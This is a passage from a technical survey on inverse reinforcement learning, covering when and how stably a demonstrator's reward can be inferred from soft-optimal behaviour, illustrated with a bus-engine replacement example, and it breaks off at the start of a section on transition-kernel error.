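Very different rewards can produce identical behaviour, even though a smooth forward map guarantees that similar rewards produce similar behaviour. To find the most an observer could learn about the reward from behaviour, suppose that the observer has unlimited data and so knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The observer also knows the transition kernel, the discount factor γ and the temperature α, but not the reward.

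### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits such a policy. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

To check that this reward works, put v into the soft Bellman equation. The expected next values cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s), and the log-sum-exp of these numbers is

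α log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/α) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, and since discounting allows only one solution, v is the soft value function. The soft-optimal policy is then exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/α) = π(a|s), as required.

Every reward r whose soft-optimal policy is π has the form r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where v is the soft value function for r. This follows from solving the formula for the soft-optimal policy, α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s), for r.

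The policy therefore does not restrict v. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values v(s), one for each state.

Subtracting the formula for one choice of v from the formula for another shows that any two rewards with the same policy differ by u(s) − γE[u(s′)] for some function u. This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied in 1999 for hard-optimal agents. If u equals a constant c in every state, shaping adds c(1−γ) to every reward, so adding a constant accounts for one of the n dimensions.

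A two-state version of Zurcher's problem shows what the other dimensions look like. An engine is either new or worn. Replacing it always gives a new engine, a worn engine stays worn until he replaces it, and a new engine that he keeps wears out with probability one half. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The three rewards in this table all produce the same policy:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
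| Keep a new engine | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09 |
| Replace a new engine | −3 | −3 | −2.50 |
| Keep a worn engine | −1 | −0.8 | −0.36 |
| Replace a worn engine | −3 | −1 | −1.19 |
| Probability of replacing a new engine | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Probability of replacing a worn engine | 31% | 31% | 31% |

Shaping reward A with u = 0 for a new engine and u = 2 for a worn one gives reward B. Reward C is the logarithm of the policy, which is the case v = 0. Even an observer who knows the policy exactly can't determine whether replacing a worn engine costs 3 or 1.

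A hard-optimal demonstrator reveals only which action is best, so the observer gets inequalities between Q values instead of equations. Under reward A, a hard-optimal Zurcher would never replace an engine. An observer who knew the running costs of 0 and 1 could conclude only that replacement costs more than 2.64. From the softmax Zurcher's behaviour, the same observer could calculate that replacement costs exactly 3.

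### Carrying the reward into a new environment

The ambiguity does not affect policy comparisons or predictions of behaviour as long as the kernel and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping raises every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, the average of u over the starting states, so this amount cancels when we compare two policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses this to compare policies without identifying the reward. It replaces the reward with the logarithm of the observed policy, which gives the correct differences in value and correctly predicts what the demonstrator would do if some actions became unavailable. We can also predict the effect of known changes in the rewards. If the price of an engine rises by 1, in units of the temperature, subtracting 1 from both replacement rewards in each column of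 the table leads to the same new policy in all three cases.

A new kernel is different. Suppose the bus company buys better engines, and a new engine now wears out with probability 0.1 per period instead of 0.5. Solving the soft Bellman equation again gives these probabilities of replacing a worn engine:

| Wear per period | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
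| 0.1 | 48% | 21% | 31% |

The three rewards fit the old record perfectly, but their predictions differ even in the direction of the change. Under A, a new engine is worth more now that it lasts longer, so Zurcher replaces worn engines more often. Under B, a new engine costs more to run than a worn one, so he replaces worn engines less often.

Reward C predicts no change in behaviour, because V = 0 solves its soft Bellman equation under every transition kernel. Using the log-policy as the inferred reward therefore only reproduces the old behaviour.

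This problem arises because the shaping term contains an average over next states, and a table of rewards r(s,a) fixes that average at its old value. Reward B subtracts 0.9 for keeping a new engine because the engine had a one-half chance of becoming worn under the old kernel. Under the new kernel, it should subtract only 0.18. If the reward could also depend on the next state, adding u(s) − γu(s′) for the state that actually follows would instead leave behaviour unchanged under every kernel.

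### Two environments or two discount factors

Watching the same demonstrator under both kernels resolves the ambiguity. A candidate reward must differ from the true one by shaping with some u under the old kernel, and also by shaping with some ũ under the new kernel. The two shaping terms must be equal for each action in each state:

| | Old kernel | New kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, new | 0.55 u(new) − 0.45 u(worn) | 0.19 ũ(new) − 0.09 ũ(worn) |
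| Keep, worn | 0.1 u(worn) | 0.1 ũ(worn) |
| Replace, new | 0.1 u(new) | 0.1 ũ(new) |
| Replace, worn | u(worn) − 0.9 u(new) | ũ(worn) − 0.9 ũ(new) |

The two middle rows make u and ũ equal in both states. The first row then requires 0.36u(new) = 0.36u(worn), so u is constant. The observer therefore knows the reward up to an additive constant, which no record of behaviour could determine, and can rule out B and C.

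Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever equations of this kind force one of the two functions to be constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn that condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let Tₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities in the first environment and T̃ₐ the matrix in the second, with discount factors γ and γ̃. Stack the blocks

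[ I − γTₐ  I − γ̃T̃ₐ ]

on top of one another, one for each action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For the buses, the coefficients in the table above give

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The first three rows are independent, and the last row is ten times the second minus nine times the third, so the rank is 3, as required for two states. If the two environments were identical, the right half of the matrix would repeat the left half and the rank would be 2.

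The two demonstrators can also share a kernel if they discount the future differently. The rank condition then simplifies to requiring that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. The bus example meets this condition because replacing an engine always leads to a new one, while keeping it sometimes leads to a worn one.

A three-state example by Rolland and colleagues fails this test. It has two actions, with transition probabilities

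| From state | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

The problem is that the choice of action never affects the chance of reaching state 3, as the last number in each group shows. With two discount factors the matrix has rank 4, one short of the 5 required. Rolland and colleagues constructed the example to show that behaviour at two discount factors doesn't always predict behaviour at a third. Their figures also imply that observing behaviour at the third would determine the reward up to an additive constant, because the matrix for all three demonstrators has the full rank of 3n − 1 = 8.

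Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the observer uses. A variable is exogenous if it depends only on its own past, like the weather in Madison. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable, the observer can never identify the reward up to a single constant, because adding a separate constant for each kind of weather changes no decision. This ambiguity matters only if someone uses the reward in a setting where the demonstrator can influence the variable, for instance by moving to a warmer city.

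An observer can predict behaviour without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour in two environments determines behaviour in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a 400-state gridworld where a random wind pushes the agent. The reward stayed unidentifiable because the wind is exogenous, but four demonstrators facing different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under new distributions.

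All this assumes that several demonstrators, or one demonstrator at different times, share the same reward. The evidence can contradict that assumption, because two policies generally give more equations than unknowns, and sometimes no reward satisfies them all. Hard-optimal demonstrators reveal less about the reward than softmax ones, even in well-chosen environments. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that recovers a state-only reward from hard-optimal behaviour, but only up to scale and an additive constant. Softmax choices also determine the scale, in units of the temperature.

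### Assumptions about the reward

With only one environment, the observer has to assume something about the reward. The simplest assumption is that part of it is known, such as the reward of one reference action in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises this by requiring only that the average reward under some fixed mixture of actions be known for each state. A common convention is to set this average to zero for a uniform mixture. Such a condition always determines exactly one reward, which is the true reward only if the true reward satisfies the condition.

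A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then have the same immediate reward, and differences between their probabilities can come only from where they lead:

α log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ ( E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b] )

The observer can solve these equations for v, up to a constant, under the same condition that makes two discount factors sufficient. The assumption is also testable, because there are usually more equations than states. In the bus example, replacing the engine raises the chance of a new engine by 0.5 if the current one is new and by 1 if it is worn. Under the assumption, the log-odds of replacing a new engine would therefore be half those of replacing a worn one. The actual log-odds are −2.41 for a new engine and −0.82 for a worn one, which rules out any reward that ignores the cost of replacement.

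For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues give a condition that one can check on the transition graph. Two states are linked if a single state leads to both under different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. A state-only reward is identifiable exactly when all states are linked. The condition fails for someone who alternates between places to sleep and places to work. One can add c to the reward of every place to sleep and subtract c/γ from that of every place to work, and after discounting, the two changes cancel over each day, whichever places the person chooses.

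A known deadline can replace a second discount factor. As the deadline approaches, the demonstrator gives less weight to where an action leads, much as a less patient person would. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and colleagues to show when a deadline is enough, assuming that the reward is the same at every step and that the observer knows what each final state is worth. In their example, place A leads to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B. The demonstrator has a choice only at A, but round trips from A take two or three steps, which have no common factor. With a deadline of seven steps, the observer can recover all three places' rewards, up to a constant, from the choices at A. The person who alternates between sleep and work can make only round trips of even length, so a deadline does not help in that case.

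Restricting the reward to a few features often makes it recoverable too. Suppose that running a new engine is free, running a worn one costs m, and replacing an engine costs c whatever its condition. Reward A has this form. Shaping it with any u other than zero would either make a new engine costly to run or make the replacement cost depend on the engine's condition, so the observer can recover both m and c exactly. Rolland and colleagues found a similar result in a model of company investment with 400 states and an exogenous productivity shock. With two demonstrators and an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the extended matrix had full rank, 803, and the weights were exactly identifiable. This result relies on the economist's knowledge of the reward's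 form, and a mistake in that form would carry over into the weights.

The observer may not know the features, or the reward may change over time. If the reward can change at each of T steps, so can v, which leaves nT free numbers. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose two ways of choosing the simplest reward that explains the behaviour.

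One is a sparsity prior, which selects a reward that changes as few times as possible. Minimising the number of changes is usually a hard combinatorial problem, but here a greedy method solves it exactly in polynomial time. It starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single reward can explain the policy throughout. It then starts another interval and continues to the beginning. This works because the length of each interval does not depend on the values passed back from the later ones: if one reward explains an interval for some final value, shaping turns it into a reward that does so for any other. (The printed proof adjusts only the reward of the interval's last step, which would itself be a change. Applying the same shaping at every step repairs the argument.)

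The other is a rank prior. Shehab and colleagues arrange the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step and look for the lowest-rank matrix consistent with the behaviour. This amounts to explaining the behaviour with the fewest features, without naming the features beforehand. Because rank is hard to minimise directly, they minimise a convex approximation instead. Both priors are forms of Occam's razor. They suit a demonstrator whose goals rarely change or depend on few features, but the policy alone is not enough to confirm this.

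### The flat directions of the loss

The same ambiguity appears in the curvature of the min-max loss. If the reward is linear, moving the parameters θ in a direction ξ changes the reward by h(s,a) = ξ·φ(s,a). The curvature in that direction is the expected discounted sum of A_h(s,a)², divided by α, where A_h is the advantage with respect to h. It is zero exactly when A_h(s,a) = 0 for every action in every state that the demonstrator can reach.

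If h gives no action an advantage, then h(s,a) + γE[u(s′)] = u(s) for every action, where u(s) is the expected discounted total of h from state s. Therefore h(s,a) = u(s) − γE[u(s′)], which is potential shaping. For example, going from reward A to reward B changes the four rewards in the table by −0.9, 0, 0.2 and 2. The expected discounted total of these changes is 0 from a new engine and 2 from a worn one, whether Zurcher keeps or replaces the engine.

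Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for problems with a fixed number of steps and general state and action spaces. The Hessian is zero in exactly the directions that leave the distribution of trajectories unchanged. These directions consist of shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never arise. They are the same at every θ because the shaping condition does not involve θ, and every soft-optimal policy gives every action positive probability and so can reach the same states.

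This property is unusually strong. In general, a flat Hessian at one point does not prove that a parameter is unidentifiable, since x⁴ has zero curvature at x = 0 and still has a unique minimum there. A curved Hessian at one point also does not rule out flat stretches elsewhere. In the softmax model, an observer can compute the Hessian at any convenient θ, even a wrong one, and find which combinations of parameters the data could ever determine. The sizes of the nonzero curvatures vary with θ, and they matter when the policy is only an estimate.

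### Smoothness without identification

The theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that a smooth forward map can send an n-dimensional family of rewards to the same policy. Smoothness also doesn't guarantee that the observer learns everything except v. For that, the observer must be able to infer every difference in Q within a state from the policy, which is impossible in another smooth model.

Replace the entropy bonus with (α/2)(1 − Σₐ q(a)²), which is α times a member of the family of Tsallis entropies. Like ordinary entropy, it rewards spreading probability over several actions. Maximising Σₐ q(a)Q(s,a) plus this bonus, subject to the probabilities being non-negative and adding up to 1, gives

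q(a) = max(0, (Q(s,a) − c(s))/α)

where c(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is known as sparsemax, because it assigns probability zero to every action whose Q is at or below c(s).

In the two-action example with γ = 0, the second action has probability (1 + θ/α)/2 when θ lies between −α and α. Below that range the probability is 0, and above it the probability is 1. The value function is

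- 0 for θ ≤ −α,
- (α + θ)²/(4α) for −α ≤ θ ≤ α,
- θ for θ ≥ α.

Its slope is the probability of the second action, which never jumps and never changes faster than 1/(2α) per unit of θ. The value function is therefore smooth in the strict sense. (It is the same parabola as in Norets's example with a uniformly distributed state.) At α = 1 the two models give these probabilities:

| θ | Softmax | Sparsemax |
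|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 |

The observer can calculate θ in every row from the softmax probabilities. If a sparsemax demonstrator always takes the second action, the observer learns only that θ is at least 1. In general, a sparsemax policy determines the exact differences in Q between actions with positive probability, but for an action with probability zero it gives only the bound Q(s,a) ≤ c(s). Hard-optimal behaviour gives the same kind of inequality. The flat directions under sparsemax also depend on θ. The curvature is 1/(2α) at θ = 0 and zero at θ = 2α, so a Hessian computed at one point gives little information about the curvature at another.

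Rolland and colleagues write that their results extend to demonstrators with any strongly convex regulariser in place of entropy. The extension must also require that every action has positive probability, because the sum of squares is strongly convex but can lead a demonstrator to give some actions zero probability. The softmax theorem needs this condition too, because log π(a|s) is not finite when π(a|s) = 0. A demonstrator who follows the softmax model meets the condition, because the rate at which entropy increases with an action's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

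Kinks, on the other hand, need not make the ambiguity any worse. Under Boltzmann rationality, where a softmax acts on the hard-optimal values, the forward map has kinks. All actions still have positive probability, so the policy determines Q*(s,a) up to a number v(s) for each state. The hard Bellman equation then gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) + α log maxᵦ π(b|s′) ]

As in the smooth model, any function v is possible and each v gives exactly one reward, so the observed behaviour leaves n numbers undetermined.

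## Does a smooth forward map make the inferred reward stable?

An observer never has the demonstrator's exact policy, because the record is finite and real demonstrators follow the softmax formula only roughly. Inference is stable if a small error in the policy leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Smoothness guarantees the reverse, that similar rewards produce similar behaviour. Stable inference needs different rewards to produce clearly different behaviour, and they may not do so under a smooth map.

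Both properties concern the curvature of the min-max loss. When θ moves, the model's feature totals change by the Hessian, averaged along the way, times the move. If the curvature in every direction lies between m and L, then

m ‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ change in feature totals ≤ L ‖θ − θ′‖

Smoothness supplies L. Stable inference needs a positive m, and the softmax model doesn't supply one. In flat directions the curvature is zero, and in other directions it can come arbitrarily close to zero. The two-action example with γ = 0 and α = 1 has no flat directions:

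| θ | Probability p of the second action | Change in p per unit of θ | Change in θ per unit of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The third column never exceeds 0.25, but the fourth has no upper limit.

A smoother forward map can even make inference less stable. At θ = 1, the rate in the last column is 2,200 for α = 0.1, 5.1 for α = 1 and 40 for α = 10. A demonstrator's preferences are hard to infer when the demonstrator almost always makes the same choice or chooses almost at random.

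### Rare actions

Consistent behaviour makes the inferred reward sensitive to small errors in the estimated policy, because every reward that fits a policy contains the term α log π(a|s). For fixed values v(s), the slope of this term is α/π(a|s), which is large when an action is rare. If an action has probability 0.002 and the observer estimates 0.001, the recovered reward is too low by α log 2 = 0.69α. The same error of 0.001 in a probability of one half shifts the reward by only 0.002α. If an action never appears in the record, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity unless the observer sets a floor. Lowering that floor from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the inferred reward by a further 2.3α, even though the evidence is the same.

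Rare actions also make inference sensitive to small flaws in the behavioural model. Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax formula at α = 1, except that in 1% of decisions their attention lapses and they pick an action at random. This changes the probability of either action by at most 0.005. For θ = 1 the observer infers 0.99, but for θ = 6.9 the observer infers 5.1, because lapses account for most choices of the first action. The estimate never exceeds 5.3, no matter how large θ is.

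### The STARC distance

Whether 5.1 is a bad estimate of 6.9 depends on what counts as an error. Both values imply that the second action is better. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) counts an inferred reward as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or, in a looser version, if it has the same optimal policies. Both versions treat every mistake as equally serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces them with a distance between rewards called STARC ("standardised reward comparison").

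The STARC distance between two rewards is half the length of the difference between their standardized versions, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. To standardize a reward r, we find the shortest reward among those that differ from r by potential shaping, then divide it by its length unless it is zero. If rewards can depend on the next state, the candidates also include rewards with the same average over next states.

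Rewards A, B and C from the bus example have the same smallest version: 0.66 for keeping a new engine, −1.54 for replacing it, 0.64 for keeping a worn engine and 0.23 for replacing that. The distance between any two of them is therefore zero. In general the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 between a reward that ranks policies and one that is indifferent among them. (Skalse and Abate also give roughly 0.5 for rewards at right angles, but their formula gives 0.71.)

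The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards limits the harm from optimising the inferred one. Suppose a new policy scores at least as high as the old one under the inferred reward. Switching to it causes a loss under the true reward of at most a constant times the STARC distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. For any two rewards, some such switch causes a loss of at least another constant times the distance. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

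Dividing by the length removes the scale of the reward. In the two-action example, the distance between two values of θ is 0 if they have the same sign and 1 if they have opposite signs. An observer who assumes the wrong temperature makes no error by this measure, because the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. The scale still affects predictions. If θ = 1 and α = 1, an observer who assumes α = 2 infers θ = 2. If the reward of the first action then rises by 2, the demonstrator takes the second action 27% of the time, but the observer predicts 50%.

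### Separation and perturbation

Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The demonstrator has reward r and behaves according to a model g, while the observer assumes a model f and infers some reward r̂ with f(r̂) = g(r). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if r̂ is always within ε of r and some conditions that exclude degenerate cases also hold. For example, f must be able to produce every policy that g produces.

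The softmax model meets this condition whenever g gives every action positive probability. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax model is ε-robust to g exactly when the demonstrator always behaves like a soft-optimal demonstrator whose reward is within ε of their own. Learning g from the same record is not a general solution. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an algorithm favouring jointly simple explanations can't learn both a reward and a behavioural model from one data set.

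An observer rarely knows g, so Skalse and Abate ask which models f are robust to every g close to f. A δ-perturbation of f is a different model whose policy is within δ of f's policy for every reward. A model is ε/δ-separating if rewards more than ε apart always give policies more than δ apart. They prove that f is ε/δ-separating if and only if it is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation that produces only policies f can produce.

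For the proof, first suppose f is separating and the observer infers r̂ for a demonstrator with reward r, so that f(r̂) = g(r). Because g is a δ-perturbation of f, f(r) is within δ of g(r), which equals f(r̂). Since f is separating, r and r̂ are within ε of each other. Conversely, suppose f is not separating, so that two rewards more than ε apart have policies within δ of each other. Let g swap these two policies and agree with f everywhere else. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f, and an observer who assumes f infers each of these rewards when the other is true.

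Skalse and Abate next prove that no continuous behavioural model is ε/δ-separating in the STARC distance, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. This covers the softmax model at every temperature. The simplest reason is that the rewards θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 rank policies in opposite orders but give nearly the same policy. The theorem still holds if every reward must have the same length, because shaping can lengthen a tiny reward without changing how it ranks policies.

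In the bus example, shaping with u = 0 for a new engine and u = 10 for a worn one adds −4.5, 0, 1 and 10 to the four rewards. On its own, this shaping term makes Zurcher choose between keeping and replacing by the toss of a coin. Adding or subtracting one hundredth of the smallest version of reward A gives two rewards of exactly the same length:

| | Reward D | Reward E |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | −4.49 | −4.51 |
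| Replace a new engine | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Keep a worn engine | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Replace a worn engine | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Probability of replacing a new engine | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Probability of replacing a worn engine | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Best policy | Never replace | Always replace |
| Worst policy | Always replace | Never replace |

The STARC distance between D and E is 1, the largest possible, and we can bring their policies as close together as we like by shrinking the multiplier below one hundredth. The proof uses only continuity, so a smoother model would do no better. A discontinuous model can do better in the case of one state and two actions. There the hard-optimal policy jumps as θ changes sign, so we can recover the sign despite a small error in the policy. In any larger problem the hard-optimal model also fails, but because rewards that order policies differently can share an optimal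 policy.

How much this theorem matters depends on the stakes. For a new engine, the best and worst policies under reward D differ by only 0.22 over the whole discounted future, in units of the temperature. If the randomness in Zurcher's choices comes from reasons the observer can't see, he hardly cares which policy he gets. If it comes from mistakes, a unit of temperature could matter a lot to him, and a novice who chooses almost at random could lose a lot from an inference that gets the order backwards.

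### Restricting the rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss restricting the set of rewards to exclude such pairs. Setting a minimum length for the reward as written does not exclude D and E, but setting a minimum above 0.018 for its smallest version does, because the smallest versions of D and E have length 0.018.

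A maximum length is needed too. With one state, three actions and α = 1, the rewards (0, −20, −30) and (0, −30, −20) are 0.33 apart in STARC distance, but under either one the demonstrator chooses the first action in all but about one in 500 million decisions. With both limits and finitely many states and actions, the softmax model is separating, meaning that for every ε there is some positive δ, because a continuous one-to-one map on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse. The δ may still be far too small to be useful.

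Any restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Skalse and Abate also suggest a probabilistic version. The inferred reward is within ε of the truth with probability at least 95% if the true reward belongs to a set with probability 95%, the model is ε-robust on that set, and the observer always picks a reward from the set when one fits. Other kinds of restriction can also weaken their theorems that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or transition kernel can cause a large STARC error.

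### Curvature bounded below

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked the same question two years earlier in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reached a more hopeful answer. They measure reward error as the squared distance between parameters, and error in the behavioural model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed policy from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

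Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result for continuous actions. For any record and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half its largest possible value. This demonstrator is much more likely than the model to take actions in very narrow intervals around the recorded ones, but only at the true θ. The intervals are narrow enough to keep the divergence small, yet they contain the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias would have to be aimed at the observer's particular record.

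Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity: for every state and action, log π(a|s;θ) curves downward in θ at a rate of at least c. The bound on the expected squared error is then

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where θ̂ is the estimate and θ* the truth. With unlimited data, this has a short proof. Let ℓ(θ) be the average of −log π(a|s;θ) over the demonstrator's behaviour, where π is the assumed model. Since θ̂ minimises ℓ, and ℓ curves upward at a rate of at least c, ℓ(θ*) exceeds ℓ(θ̂) by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². No model can bring ℓ below the entropy of the demonstrator's own choices, and ℓ(θ*) exceeds that entropy by exactly the divergence. (The printed proof ends by treating a different term as a divergence, which it is not.)

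The constant c can be very small. In the two-action example at α = 1, it is p(1−p) at the largest θ the observer allows. If |θ| is at most 5, the factor 2/c is 301, so a divergence of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.55 in θ. If |θ| can reach 10, the factor is 44,000 and the same divergence allows an error of up to 6.6. No positive c works if θ is unbounded.

Log-concavity can also fail altogether, as in a gridworld from Hong and colleagues where moving up is the best action when θ is low or high but not in between. It can fail even for the soft-optimal model. In the earlier road network with two junctions, the probability of heading for the second junction is (1 + exp(θ))/(2 + exp(θ)), and its logarithm curves upward at θ = 0.

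The proof needs only the average ℓ to curve upward, which is much easier to satisfy. With unlimited data and a linear reward, the average weighted by the discounts γᵗ is proportional to the min-max loss, which is convex however the demonstrator behaves. Only the lower limit m on the curvature still has to be established.

A bound on the third derivative can supply m. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of steps, the curvature changes at a rate of at most a constant R times the curvature. The curvature therefore shrinks no faster than exponentially as θ moves, so computing the Hessian at one point gives a lower bound on the curvature nearby. In the two-action example at α = 1, R is 1, and the curvature of 0.25 at θ = 0 guarantees at least 0.0017 at θ = 5. The actual value there is 0.0066. In longer problems the guarantee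 covers a much smaller region, because R grows with the square of the number of steps. With ten steps, feature vectors of length at most 1 and temperature 1, R is about 110, so the guaranteed curvature falls by a factor of e for every 0.009 that θ moves.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether small model errors cause large reward errors in practice. In three gridworlds, the unknown θ was the reward at a goal, and the agent could settle for a smaller reward at a nearer waypoint. The demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, θ was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated demonstrators misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning to play. In every case the reward error rose gradually with the divergence.

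Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then shifted the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the human policy, and the error in the inferred pad position fell along with the divergence.

These results make it less likely that realistic biases behave like the adversarial construction, but the tests were mild. Each experiment had one unknown number within a known range, so the observer couldn't confuse one feature with another. The human test also moved the model directly towards the truth, whereas a researcher improving a model could easily fix one bias and leave another.

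The theoretical bounds are far too loose to explain these results. With the gridworlds' five actions and a true goal reward of 3, Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence is 500 when the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.97 and the observer assumes 0.98. But the divergence can't exceed 6.9 if the assumed model gives every action a probability of at least 0.001.

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the work of Hong and colleagues. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which potential shaping usually rules out. Strong log-concavity is "rather opaque", and Hong and colleagues don't establish that it normally holds. The distance between two rewards' parameters is also a poor indication of how the rewards rank policies. Hong and colleagues list all three among their own limitations.

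The third objection is why the two papers can reach such different conclusions without contradicting each other. The ordinary distance between rewards D and E is 0.036, so confusing them is a negligible error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it is the largest possible error by the STARC distance.

### Weighting errors by the demonstrator's behaviour

More recent work gets stability by changing what the observer tries to recover. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select, from all the rewards that fit the policy, the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that occur when the demonstrator acts. They measure errors using the same average. The selected reward is an orthogonal projection of α log π, so the projection cannot enlarge an error in α log π.

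If every candidate policy gives each action at least some minimum probability, the divergence between policies bounds the squared error in α log π. The bound contains the factor log(1/minimum) + 2, which rises only from 8.9 to 15.8 when the minimum falls from 0.001 to 0.000001. The logarithm of a small probability is still sensitive to changes in that probability, but the rare action now has little weight in the error.

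In the two-action example, the weighted error is the error in θ times √(p(1−p)). Mistaking a demonstrator with θ = 4.6 for one with θ = 6.9 counts as an error of 0.23 instead of 2.3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight parameter errors by the Hessian, which in this example gives the same measure up to a factor that depends on the temperature. Their guarantee does not require the reward to be identifiable, because flat directions have zero weight. Such measures suit predictions of behaviour under familiar conditions, but they understate the error when conditions change. For example, these two demonstrators behave very differently once the first action becomes more rewarding.

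The observer can also add the missing curvature with a penalty. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) subtracts a penalty on the reward from the observer's objective and shows that, if the penalty's curvature is at least μ, the reward error is at most 1/μ times the error in how often the policy visits each state and action. But the penalty biases the estimates. In the two-action example, adding 0.005θ² to the loss, which makes μ 0.01, changes the estimate from 4.6 to 3.14 for p = 0.99 and from 6.9 to 3.34 for p = 0.999. The estimates are stable largely because they no longer depend much on the data. The proof assumes that the final policy matches the demonstrator's exactly, which a fixed penalty generally prevents, but the bound still holds if one measures the policy error from the penalised solution instead.

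*Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always output a single reward under which every policy performs about as well as it does under the expert's own reward, even if the algorithm knows the environment and the expert's exact policy.

When the behavioural model is wrong, an estimate can be stable and still be wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees hold for demonstrators who are not soft-optimal for any reward under consideration, but they concern the distance to the best-fitting reward. For the demonstrator with occasional lapses and θ = 6.9, the best-fitting value is 5.1, and more data brings the estimate closer to 5.1.

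## What happens when the assumed transition kernel is wrong?

Every formula for the inferred reward contains an average over next states, and so far we have assumed that the observer computes this average with the true transition kernel. In practice, the observer estimates the kernel from limited data, builds a simulator, or guesses. The observer may also be watching a demonstrator whose car, robot or road network differs from their own.

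For a fixed reward, a small error in the kernel has a limited effect on the soft-optimal policy. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove that this policy is Lipschitz in the kernel. They measure kernel error in L1, as the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities for the state and action where that sum is largest. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.9, an L1 error of 0.001 changes the action probabilities in any state by at most 0.30 in total. When the observer instead infers the reward from the policy, the size of the error depends on which value function the observer uses.

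### The error for a fixed value function

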